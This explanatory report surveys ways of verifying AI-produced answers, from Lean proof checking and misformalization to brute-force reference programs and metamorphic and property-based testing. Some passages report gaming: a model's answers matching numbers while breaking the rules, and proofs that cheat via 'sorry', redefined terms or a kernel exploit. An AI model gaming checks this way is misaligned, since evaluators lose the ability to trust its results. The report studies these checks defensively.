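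In the record problem, each of the seven rows has six numbers and starts with 0, which gives 15 differences per row and 105 in total. All 105 must be different positive whole numbers, so no solution can have a largest entry below 105. The published record is 112. If someone submits rows with a largest entry of 111, the checker can confirm the improvement, but it can't determine whether 110 or 105 is possible. The verifier also has to know the current record, since beating an outdated one proves little.

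The formula problems are different because the verifier can already compute the integral numerically to many digits and lacks only the exact formula. Twenty matching digits do not prove a formula correct, and Wang and colleagues call such formulas strong conjectures until someone proves them. A submitted program can also match the digits without containing a formula, by repeating the numerical integration or storing the result.

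To prevent this, Wang and colleagues show at most five significant digits in the prompt and have a language model inspect the submitted code for forbidden operations. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex, 50 of its answers matched the number but broke the rules, and it solved only 10 problems under the full rules. Without the inspection, the numerical test would have counted several times as many problems as solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inspecting model can miss a loophole or reject a legitimate formula, so part of the verdict depends on a model's judgement. Experts in the relevant fields checked the six new results in the paper.

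### Checking a proof about every input

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open mathematical questions ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, so they fit neither HorizonMath nor Epoch's Open Problems. The claim that a program is right on every input is also a general statement, and random tests may reveal little about whether it is true. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a program fails on one random input in 10,000, it passes 1,000 independent tests with probability (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%.

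A proof checker can confirm such a claim for all inputs at once. It reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. The kernel doesn't need to find the proof, and its check doesn't depend on where the proof came from.

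For the weights, the verifier would state in Lean that for every list, the program's output is the difference of some split, and no split has a smaller difference. Another person or an AI model must then prove this. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the program is right on every list, including lists of forty large weights whose answers the verifier could never work out. The greedy program has a known counterexample, so only the negation of the statement can be proved for it.

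Finding the proof may be much harder than writing the program. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 tasks that came with formal specifications. If a program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. Of the 142 programs that passed, the model proved 29 correct and none wrong. The other 113 may well be correct, but a verifier who insisted on a proof could not accept them.

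Newer models are better at proving things, at least in mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, reports a test on 100 statements that were not open problems. Claude Opus 5 proved an average of 39 in a single try without tools, and 68 when it could use Lean while working.

#### FrontierMath Erdős

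FrontierMath Erdős tests whether AI systems can settle 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. For each conjecture, a system must prove either the statement or its negation, so there is a proof to check even when the answer is "no", unless the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

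With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. One of the settled conjectures is about graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that two colours are nearly enough to give joined vertices different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however strictly one limits the number of edges that spoil the two-colouring. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the limit is strict enough. This is a claim about every graph within the limit, finite or infinite, so a script like Nechita's would have nothing to test.

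The system that submits the proof may also try to cheat. In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and a submission can redefine a term so that a hard conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept only proofs that pass Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It tests these things:

- The submission proves exactly the verifier's statement.
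- Every definition behind the statement is unchanged.
- The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out "sorry".
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when it goes through it again from the beginning.

Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated environment, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. The verifier still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and that environment. This is far less than trusting a separate checker for each problem, but any of the three could still have flaws. Firsching and colleagues mention an exploit of the kernel, which has since been fixed.

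#### OEIS Open

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) uses the same approach for 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With a budget of up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. Some of the proofs he accepted refute a conjecture with a single input. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 that an upper bound on one sequence holds for all *n* ≥ 1, and a model proved that it fails at *n* = 550,172.

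A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because Lean's mathematical library lacks results the argument depends on. A checker that requires a formal proof counts this as a failure. Simpler checkers avoid this problem, which is one reason Epoch AI did not use Lean for its Open Problems. It also wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean today.

### Stating the claim correctly

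A proof checker accepts any valid proof of a formal statement, even if the statement isn't what the verifier meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 4 − 7 is 0. Suppose the verifier uses natural numbers for the weights and defines the difference of a split as the first sum minus the second. Putting every weight in the second group then gives a difference of 0 for any list. A program that always prints 0 then has a valid proof of correctness, but a program that correctly prints 2 for the weights 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4 has none.

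Firsching and colleagues use the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the group's collection of 7,559 statements. In 140 cases, the person or model that wrote the Lean version had misrepresented the source, for example by omitting a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents something, such as subtraction, and 9 came from its syntax. In the remaining 39, the source itself was incomplete or wrong. For instance, the published wording of one Erdős problem left out an upper bound, which made the question trivial.

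The collection uses several methods to catch such errors, none of which requires solving the open problem. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and language models compare the formal version with the source text. Contributors also prove simple facts about each new definition. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But Lean assigns every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Anyone who had tried to prove that *x* + 1 satisfies it would have noticed the error. The collection now has 2,144 test statements of this kind.

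Solved cases of an open problem serve the same purpose. Firsching and colleagues give the Hadamard conjecture as an example. A contributor can state the solved cases up to *k* = 166 and the case *k* = 167 (order 668) alongside the general claim for order 4*k*. If a program then disproves a solved case, the definition of a Hadamard matrix must be wrong.

Automated provers also regularly search the collection for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, most turn out to be misformalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the statement, and people inspect every result on an open conjecture before it counts.

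Even so, when Firsching and colleagues audited 100 of their statements, they found 14 that did not match the source, and they treat this number as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 had changed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four could not be proved as written, which would cause false rejections. Three were weaker than the intended claim and could lead to false acceptances.

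The share of wrong statements may be higher among those a model proves, because a misstated conjecture is often easier to settle. Adamczewski expects this for OEIS Open. An AI agent had written the Lean versions of its conjectures, and he used them without further review, although he thinks some are probably wrong. Statements about whole numbers leave less room for error than statements about more complicated objects. When he ran Comparator on the 147 proofs that an earlier checking program had accepted, it did not confirm the proofs for five conjectures, whose Lean versions turned out to be defective. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures. An automatic process wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them against the original problem.

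It helps if the statement was written before the solution, because its author can't have adapted it to a particular proof. In 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps. Formal Conjectures already contained the conjecture in Lean, so others could confirm the counterexample against a statement that people had reviewed before anyone knew the answer.

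In November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he published only in Lean. According to CzechCrunch's news report *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, the accompanying explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has produced a version that people could read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reportedly compiled the code independently. Experts still had to establish that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis and does not depend on non-standard assumptions. Some of OpenAI's recent Lean proofs had reportedly fallen short on these two points. To check them, experts don't need to read the 250,000 pages, only the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms.

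## Computing expected outputs with a slow program

Often the hard part of a task is making the program fast. For a short list of weights, anyone can find the smallest difference by trying every split, which programmers call "brute force", but a long list needs a faster method. A verifier who can't write the fast program may still be able to write a slow one, run it on small inputs and compare its outputs with the candidate program's. The verifier uses the slow program as a reference program, taking its outputs as the expected outputs.

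### Trying every split

For the weights, the slow program takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from itertools import product

def smallest_difference(weights):
    first, *rest = weights
    best = sum(weights)
    for signs in product([1, -1], repeat=len(rest)):
        difference = first + sum(s * w for s, w in zip(signs, rest))
        best = min(best, abs(difference))
    return best
```

The first weight's group is fixed, and every other weight gets the sign +1 if it joins the first and −1 if it goes to the other group. The loop tries every choice of signs and keeps the smallest difference. The code follows the one-line specification from the beginning almost word for word.

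For 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the loop tries all 16 splits and the program returns 0. The greedy program prints 4, so the verifier can detect the error by comparing the outputs, without first working out that a balanced split exists or why the greedy method misses it.

A list of 20 weights has 524,288 splits, and a list of 60 has about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. At 100 million splits per second, searching them all takes about 0.005 seconds for 20 weights and about 180 years for 60. The verifier therefore runs the comparison on short lists, and it catches a faulty program only if the program fails on at least one of them.

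A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, because the slow program can print the better split it found as a witness. When the two programs agree, the reliability of the verdict depends on whether the slow program is correct and how well the lists were chosen.

### Having a model write the slow program

In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could write the slow program. They took problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming contests and practice. Each site has an online judge, which runs submitted programs on hidden tests under a time limit.

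The model was ChatGPT Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-3.5 that could run Python. Zhang and colleagues gave it each problem statement with the same instructions, which told it to use a brute-force algorithm and described how an exhaustive search works. If the program failed the examples in the statement, they asked for another. The model also wrote a program to generate random inputs and another to reject invalid ones. No input variable could be longer than 10, and the system skipped any input on which the brute-force program timed out.

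In one problem, a mechanic of rank *r* needs *r* × *n*² minutes to repair *n* cars, and the task is to share the cars among several mechanics so that the last one finishes as early as possible. For ten cars and mechanics of rank 4, 2, 3 and 1, the slow program tries all 286 ways to share the work. The best takes 16 minutes and gives four cars to the mechanic of rank 1 and two to each of the others. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a solution in the ordinary way, the model wrote a greedy program that passed the examples in the statement but gave a different answer from the slow program on this input. A second candidate used binary search, which picks a time, counts how many cars the mechanics could finish within it, and then raises or lowers the time. That program matched the slow one, and the online judge accepted it and rejected the greedy program.

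To find out how often the slow programs were right, Zhang and colleagues submitted them to the online judges. If a program ran out of time or crashed, an experienced contestant read it and decided whether it would have given the right answers. The researchers also had the model write efficient solutions for comparison, and didn't count a solution as wrong just for being too slow.

| Problems | Right when the model wrote a slow program | Right when it wrote an efficient one |
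|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (35 recent problems) | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests (165 problems from Codeforces) | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval (short functions described in words) | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The time limit did not count, so the efficient programs failed because their answers were wrong. An efficient solution needs an idea that the problem statement doesn't give, and the model often picked a bad one. The HumanEval functions need no such idea, and the slow version had no advantage on them.

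Zhang and colleagues then used the slow programs to choose among candidate programs. Codex, an early code-writing model, had produced 1,000 candidates for each CodeContests problem. Submitting one at random solved 0.7% of the problems, and submitting the one whose outputs best matched the slow program's solved 5.6%. With 20 candidates from ChatGPT, using the slow program raised the rate from 4.4% to 12.0%. When ChatGPT wrote the test cases directly, including the outputs, the rate reached only 6.8%. The advantage shrinks when more submissions are allowed, since random picks are more likely to include a correct candidate. With 100 submissions, the Codex candidates solved 7.5% of the problems without the slow program and 11.1% with it.

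These solving rates are far out of date, but the verdicts are still informative. On CodeContests, the verdicts agreed with the online judge 94.8% of the time, although only 72% of the slow programs were right. This is probably because nearly all the candidates were wrong, and even an incorrect reference program rejects most wrong candidates. Agreement can therefore be high even when the reference program would also reject a correct candidate. On LeetCode, where more of the slow programs were right, agreement was only 74.3%. Part of that gap may come from candidates that gave correct answers but were too slow for the judge, which inputs of length 10 would not reveal.

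### A card game that the model could not solve directly

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) mostly builds tests for problems that already have correct solutions written by people. In an appendix, it adapts the method from ALGO to work without those solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not directly solve the example problem, ABC301C from the Japanese contest site AtCoder.

The game uses two rows with the same number of cards. Each card shows a lowercase letter or the symbol @. The player must replace every @ with one of the letters a, t, c, o, d, e and r, and may rearrange the cards within each row. The program has to decide whether the two rows can be made identical. Each row can have up to 200,000 cards.

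The model's slow program tries every way of replacing the @ symbols in both rows, sorts each row alphabetically and compares them. It prints "Yes" if it finds a match and "No" otherwise. For the rows "c@t" and "ta@", each @ has seven possible replacements, so there are 49 combinations. One of them replaces the first @ with "a" and the second with "c". Both rows then contain a, c and t, so the program prints "Yes".

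An efficient solution counts the letters in each row instead. When one row has more of a letter, the other must make up the difference with its @ cards, which is possible only if it has enough of them and the letter is one of the seven. A program that omits the second condition would print "Yes" for "b@" and "a@", because each row lacks one letter and has one @. The slow program tries all 49 combinations, finds no match because an @ cannot become a "b", and prints "No", which exposes the mistake.

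He and colleagues report that the slow program's outputs agreed with the online judge in every case, and that the program is usable up to about ten cards per row. However, the limit actually depends on the number of @ symbols, because each one in either row multiplies the work by seven. With ten cards per row and a "No" answer, there can be as many as 10¹⁶ combinations. This single problem, from a contest series for beginners, shows that a model can write a correct slow program for a task it fails to solve directly, but not how often this happens.

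For problems without a known solution, He and colleagues have the model write ten generators, each producing one small input meant to make a plausible program fail. The slow program supplies the expected outputs. An eleventh test uses the largest input the statement allows and measures only speed, so a candidate passes it by printing anything before the time limit. The greedy weight-splitter would pass such a test with sixty weights, since it is very fast and the test doesn't check its answer. In a trial on 165 AtCoder problems, tests built this way still accepted 17.67% of the wrong programs.

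### How current systems use slow programs

Systems that solve contest problems with newer models still rely on this method. In *CP-Agent* (2026), the tool that produces test cases starts by asking for a C++ program that uses only simple, exhaustive approaches and puts correctness before efficiency. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, describe a more elaborate arrangement, in which four agents (copies of one model with different instructions) plan a solution, write it, build tests for it and attack it. They call the agent that builds the tests the Oracle. It works in these steps:

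1. It writes a generator that prints a different valid input for each random seed, a validator that checks whether an input obeys the limits in the statement and, where needed, a checker for the outputs.
2. It writes a reference program, which must reproduce the sample outputs in the statement.
3. It generates more inputs and certifies each resulting test with the best judge available. This is the checker if there is one, then a solution taken to be correct, and failing that an exact comparison of outputs.
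4. It keeps the tests if a large enough share of them pass. If not, it discards them and tries another kind of reference program.

The validator matters because an invalid input can cause a correct program to be rejected. For example, if the problem statement guarantees at least one weight but the generator produces an empty list, the program may crash.

Li and colleagues tell the model in the checker's instructions that verifying a solution is far easier than computing it. In the weights example, this holds for checking a split but not for checking that no better split exists. They allow for this by letting the checker compute the answer by brute force when only one answer is correct. The checker then works as a second reference program.

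The agent that writes the solution can also write a slow program to check it. Li and colleagues ask the model for a brute-force Python program and a generator of small inputs, for example with at most six items and values up to 10. The brute-force program may take exponential time but must finish within five seconds on each input. It must first reproduce the sample outputs. If it can't, it has a bug or the model has misunderstood the problem, and the model must revise it. Once it reproduces them, the system compares its outputs with those of the C++ solution on random small inputs.

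By contrast, when writing the Oracle's reference program, the model should avoid exponential search on the first attempt unless the test inputs are certain to be tiny, and must not use it on later attempts. This permits larger test inputs, but a faster reference program takes more insight to write, so it is more likely to contain the same mistake as the candidate.

The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Solvita solved with three models. "Trained" means an agent could use a memory of what had worked on earlier problems.

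| Configuration | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one solution, without agents | 40.0% | 44.9% | 33.9% |
| Four untrained agents | 67.7% | 66.0% | 55.5% |
| Only the Oracle trained | 74.1% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| Full system | 82.4% | 80.6% | 69.7% |

Adding the agents produces the largest gain, but this step introduces planning, repeated repairs, tests and attacks together. No experiment removes only the slow program, so its contribution is unknown. It is also unclear whether the full system is necessary, because Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent, solved 81.8% of the same problems with GPT-5.4, one problem fewer than the full system.

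Li and colleagues also tested the Oracle separately on programs known to be right or wrong. With GPT-5.4, its tests rejected 79.8% of the wrong programs and accepted 96.1% of the correct ones. They attribute the wrong programs that these tests missed to subtle bugs that only inputs designed to expose them would reveal. Adding the attacking agent raised the share of wrong programs rejected to 90.6% and lowered the share of correct programs accepted to 95.4%.

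### Errors that small inputs miss

Some errors appear only when the input is large enough. The greedy method always finds the best split of four weights or fewer, so it would pass every comparison limited to such lists. It can fail with five weights, but if each weight is 1, 2 or 3, the only combination it gets wrong is 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, which it splits into 7 and 5 instead of 6 and 6. Ten of the 243 possible ordered lists contain that combination, so there is about a 28% chance that none of thirty random lists would include it.

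Testing every small input is safer when there are few enough of them. The test generator in *AutoCode* (2025) does this where the problem allows it, then adds large random inputs, extreme values and inputs that make inefficient programs slow. There are 1,111,110 lists of one to six weights between 1 and 10, and none has more than 32 splits, so a computer can test every list. If the slow program is right and the candidate agrees with it on every list, the candidate is right within this range.

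"Small" should refer to the amount of searching, which here depends on the number of weights, not on how heavy they are. Five weights of one billion each have only 16 splits, but every best split puts three billion in one group. That is more than an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold, so a candidate written in C++ may print a wrong answer. A generator that keeps all values below 10 would never reveal this. Python is a good language for the slow program because its integers have no such limit.

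Other errors depend on the length of the list. Suppose a candidate searches exhaustively for up to 20 weights and switches to the greedy method for longer lists. A programmer might write this in good faith to meet a time limit, and it would pass every comparison that the slow program can finish. To test longer lists, the verifier can write a faster exact program, such as one that builds the table of reachable sums, and check it against the exhaustive search on short lists. The faster program can then serve as the reference for longer lists of small weights, but neither program is practical for sixty large weights.

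### Tasks without a simple exhaustive search

An exhaustive search needs a finite set of possible answers. Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive whole numbers *x* and *y* with *x*² − 61*y*² = 1. A program that tries every *y* up to a million finds nothing, but a solution exists, and the smallest has *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980. To conclude from a failed search that there is no solution, the verifier needs a proven upper bound on the smallest solution, and finding that bound may require much of the theory behind the fast method. When the answer can be any point in a plane, a program can try the points of a fine grid, but the result is approximate and the verifier needs an argument that limits the error.

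This method also doesn't work for tasks with no small version. For example, an exhaustive search for Hadamard matrices of order 4 can test the checker, but it doesn't help find one of order 668.

For some tasks, writing even a slow program requires knowing a technique. Suppose two players take turns removing weights from either end of a row, and the task is to find how much weight the first player can collect if both play as well as possible. The program has to work backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best move for whichever player's turn it is. A verifier who doesn't know this standard technique may instead list every sequence of moves and pick the one that is best for the first player. That can give the wrong answer with only three weights, because the opponent would not cooperate. In ALGO, 28% of the slow programs for CodeContests problems were wrong, despite having passed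 the examples in the statement.

A model may also write a search that isn't exhaustive. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines solvers that language models wrote for combinatorial problems. On packing, matching and cycle-finding problems with short, clear statements, the models often capped the number of search steps and returned an unusable answer when the program hit the cap. In 170 cases, most from a handful of problems, the answer met the conditions but wasn't the best, because the search returned the first valid answer it found. These programs were written as solvers, but a reference program with this fault would record a suboptimal answer as the expected output. A slow program should therefore stop with an error when it runs out of time, and the verifier should drop that input, as Zhang and colleagues did.

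### When both programs misread the task

Suppose the verifier takes "two groups" to mean the two parts made by cutting the list at a single point. A slow program based on this reading tries every cut. For 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 it compares 8 + 7 with 6 + 5 + 4 and prints 0. For 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 it prints 2. Both answers are correct, so the program passes if these are the examples in the statement. For 8, 6, 5, 4, 7 it prints 2, because the best cut gives 14 and 16, but the correct answer is 0, since the weights are the same as in the first example. A candidate program based on the same reading also prints 2, so comparing the two outputs reveals no error.

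This is a shared error, in which programs meant to be independent produce the same wrong output. It is a particular danger when one model writes both programs. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* compares solvers written in plain Python with solvers that use OR-Tools, Google's library for optimisation problems. On some problems both versions failed, and the paper attributes this to the model making the same mistake each time it turned the statement into formal conditions. Each model's plain Python programs gave roughly 170 to 190 of their wrong answers on these problems. More test inputs can't expose such an error, and comparing more programs may not either if their authors read the statement in the same way.

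### What the verifier still has to know

Zhang and colleagues argue that their method replaces checking a model's solution with checking its brute-force program, which is much easier. This is fair for the weights, because the slow program is a few lines long and a reader can compare each line with the specification without knowing any algorithm for the task.

That reader must still know exactly what counts as a possible answer, whether the search covers all of them, and how to compare two of them. In the weights example, the reader must know that every weight belongs to exactly one group, that the order of the list doesn't matter, and whether a group may be empty. The Python program above allows an empty group, which is a mistake if the task requires both groups to be non-empty.

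Coverage is easier to test. The program can count the possibilities it tries, and the verifier can work out what the count should be for a tiny input. For example, three weights have four splits, so a count of three shows that the program missed at least one. The version with a single cut would give that count if it also allowed an empty group.

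## Building inputs with known answers and testing relations between outputs

An exhaustive search supplies expected outputs only for short lists of weights. To test a program on sixty weights, a verifier can choose the answer first and then build a list with that answer. It can also run the program on two related lists and check whether the outputs are consistent, even if it knows neither answer.

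### Choosing the answer first

To build a list with a best difference of 0, the verifier fills one group with random weights, say 10, 7 and 3. It fills the other group with random weights too, except for the last, which it chooses to make the totals equal. After 8 and 6, the last weight must be 6 for both groups to total 20. The verifier then shuffles the weights and gives the candidate program the list 6, 10, 3, 8, 6, 7. The expected output is 0, but the greedy program prints 2.

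This takes only addition, so it works for sixty twelve-digit weights. The greedy method would almost never balance such a list exactly.

However, every list built this way has an even total and a best difference of 0. A parity program, which prints 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, passes all of these tests without looking for a split, but it is wrong for 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, where the answer is 2. A programmer could make a similar mistake in good faith by assuming that an even total always allows a balanced split, since this is nearly always true for long lists of small weights.

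To catch the parity program, the verifier needs lists with an even total and a positive best difference, and must be able to prove each answer. There are at least two ways to build them:

- Make one weight heavier than all the others together. For 20, 5, 4 and 3 the answer is 8, because the group with the 20 always weighs at least 8 more than the other.
- Build two groups with totals of 15 and 16, then multiply every weight by 10. Before the multiplication the total is odd, so the best difference is 1. Afterwards it is 10, and the total is 310.

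The parity program prints 0 for both. But these constructions only produce lists with a feature that makes the answer easy to prove. The list 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 has no such feature, so a program could pass every constructed test and still give the wrong answer for this list.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers usually set aside tests that a program has passed, but Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using them to build new ones. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that no shorter path exists. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. If the reported path goes through *b*, the shortest distances from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* must also add up to the reported total. Chen and colleagues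 show a program whose outputs break these rules on a small network because of a one-line error.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that must hold between the correct outputs for two or more related inputs. Sine is a common example. Few people could say whether a program has computed sin(1.234) correctly to 100 digits, but sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*, so the verifier can run the program on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the results, allowing for rounding. A program that mistakenly treats its input as degrees fails this test, but one that returns twice the sine passes.

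Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*ₛ, *x*_f) ⟹ *R*ₒ(*x*ₛ, *x*_f, *y*ₛ, *y*_f)

Here *x*ₛ is the source input, *x*_f is the follow-up input that the tester derives from it, and *y*ₛ and *y*_f are their outputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, the inputs and outputs together must satisfy *R*ₒ. For sine, *R*ᵢ is *x*_f = π − *x*ₛ and *R*ₒ is *y*_f = *y*ₛ.

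### Merging two weights

Suppose the verifier replaces two of the weights with their sum. This can never lower the best difference, because every split of the new list matches a split of the original list that has those two weights in the same group and the same difference.

For 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the greedy program prints 4. Merging the 5 and the 4 gives 9, 8, 7 and 6. The greedy program puts the 9 in one group and the 8 in the other, adds the 7 to the 8 and the 6 to the 9, and prints 0. Merging can't lower the best difference, so the verifier can conclude, without knowing either optimum, that at least one output is wrong and the program has a bug.

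The relation alone doesn't show which output is wrong. If the program also prints its splits, the verifier can separate the 9 in the second split back into 5 and 4. This gives 6 + 5 + 4 against 8 + 7, which shows that the first answer should have been 0. Merging exposes the error for seven of the ten possible pairs of weights, but the greedy program still prints 4 after merging 8 with 5, 8 with 4, or 7 with 6.

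Other relations hold for every correct program but don't reveal that the greedy one is wrong. Reordering the weights can't change the best difference, and it doesn't change the greedy program's output because the program sorts them first. Multiplying every weight by 10 must multiply the best difference by 10, and the greedy program satisfies this too because it still makes the same choices.

| Relation | Greedy program | Parity program |
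|---|---|---|
| Reordering the weights leaves the output unchanged | Passes | Passes |
| Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 10 | Passes | Fails when the total is odd |
| Merging two weights never lowers the output | Fails on 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | Passes |

The parity program passes the merging test because merging leaves the total unchanged. A program that always prints 0 passes all three tests.

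### A relation that determines the answer

There is a stronger relation for the weights. Let *D* be the best difference of a list, and let *a* and *b* be any two of its weights. Then

*D*(*a*, *b*, rest) = min(*D*(*a* + *b*, rest), *D*(|*a* − *b*|, rest)).

Any split puts *a* and *b* either in the same group, where they act like a single weight of *a* + *b*, or in opposite groups, where they act like a single weight of |*a* − *b*| in the heavier one's group.

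If a program is right on every list of one weight and satisfies this equation on every longer list, it is right on every list. It is right on lists of two because the equation reduces them to lists of one, then on lists of three because they reduce to lists of two, and so on.

But a verifier can test the equation on only some lists. The parity program passes on every list of two or more weights, because *a* + *b* and |*a* − *b*| are either both even or both odd. It fails only on single weights. For a list containing just 5, it prints 1, but the answer is 5 if a group may be empty. To confirm one output for forty weights, the verifier would have to apply the equation repeatedly until only single weights remain. There would be 2³⁹ of them, one for each split, so this takes as much work as an exhaustive search.

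A correct program must satisfy every true metamorphic relation, so violating one proves that the program has a bug. A wrong program can also satisfy the relation if its errors are consistent across the related inputs. Adding relations rules out more wrong programs, as the table shows, but the verifier usually can't tell whether the candidate is one of those that remain.

### Property-based testing

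A property is a condition that must hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks the condition on each. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe this as sampling from the claim

for all *x* in *X*: pre(*x*) ⟹ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *X* is the set of inputs, pre(*x*) means that *x* is valid, *f* is the program and *P* is the property. The best-known tools are QuickCheck, for the language Haskell, and Hypothesis, for Python. The tester writes the property and describes the inputs. Hypothesis then tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails, which makes the bug easier to find.

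The property can concern a single output. A sorting program's output, for example, should be in order. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sorting program that drops duplicates, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. This output is in order, so the verifier must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together the two properties determine the correct output.

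For the weights, properties of a single output are weaker, and the greedy program satisfies the obvious ones, such as never printing more than the total. A metamorphic relation can also serve as the property, with two runs of the program in each test:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 20), min_size=2, max_size=10))
def test_merging(weights):
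    a, b, *rest = weights
    assert candidate([a + b] + rest) >= candidate(weights)
```

The third line specifies lists of two to ten weights, each between 1 and 20. The test merges the first two weights and checks that the output does not decrease.

### Running a program backwards

If a second program undoes what the candidate does, the verifier can run one after the other and see whether the original input comes back. Programmers have long used such round trips. Yu and Guo (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, describe them as a general method with three modes:

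- **Forward:** the candidate runs first and the inverse program second. To test sine, the verifier checks that arcsin(sin *x*) = *x* for *x* between −π/2 and π/2.
- **Backward:** the inverse program runs first. The verifier picks a number between −1 and 1, computes its arcsine, and checks that the candidate's sine of the result is the original number.
- **Integrated:** the candidate is its own inverse, or contains it. For a program that computes 1/*x*, the verifier runs it twice.

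In backward mode, the verifier starts from an output and constructs an input that should produce it. The balanced lists of weights are built the same way, except that the list generator replaces the inverse program. A verifier can also test a factoring program by multiplying primes and asking for the factors of the product.

Yu and Guo show how a round trip can catch an error that a metamorphic relation misses. Their example is the discrete Fourier transform, which turns a sequence of numbers into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The relation is that adding 1 to the first number in the sequence must add 1 to every number in the output. A programmer has typed a wrong coefficient in an exponent, but the formula multiplies the first number by 1 whatever that coefficient is, so the relation still holds. Transforming the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and then applying the inverse reveals the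 mistake, because it doesn't return the original sequence.

A round-trip test can also miss a bug that affects both directions in the same way. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encryption method that ignores the user's key and uses a built-in one. The encrypted text looks random with either key, but decrypting it with the user's key fails, which reveals the bug. If the decryption method also used the built-in key, the text would come back intact and the test would pass.

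### What the author of a relation has to know

Whoever writes a relation needs a reason why it must hold, but doesn't need an algorithm for the task. For merging, the reason can be explained in a few sentences using only the definition of a split. Justifying the relation for the Fourier transform requires knowing the transform's formula.

One plausible but false relation for the weights is that if the number of weights is even, adding 10 to each leaves the best difference unchanged. For 5, 3, 1 and 1 the best difference is 0, since 5 = 3 + 1 + 1. Adding 10 to each gives 15, 13, 11 and 11, and the best difference becomes 2. A test of this relation would therefore reject a correct program, which prints 0 and then 2. The relation would be true if both groups had to contain the same number of weights, so a verifier who misread the task that way could even prove it.

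A relation that generally holds can also fail in edge cases. If the task requires both groups to be non-empty, merging the only two weights leaves a list with one weight, which is invalid input. The verifier has to exclude such cases, or it may fail a program that handles them correctly.

### Relations and properties written by models

Language models can propose relations quickly, but some are false. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In an early study it cites, by Luu and others, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed correct relations that human testers had missed, along with others that only sounded right. The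 best result in this part of the survey is for a program used in reactor safety design. A model found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more, but its prompts included knowledge of the field, and the method used experts' feedback to revise the results.

#### How often the relations are true

Xu and colleagues had models write metamorphic tests for Java code. Their system looks for pairs of methods that seem to belong together, such as encryption and decryption, and prompts the model for a relation between them. It then tests the relation with more inputs on the original program and on copies with deliberate faults. If the relation holds less often on the original than on the faulty copies, the system discards it.

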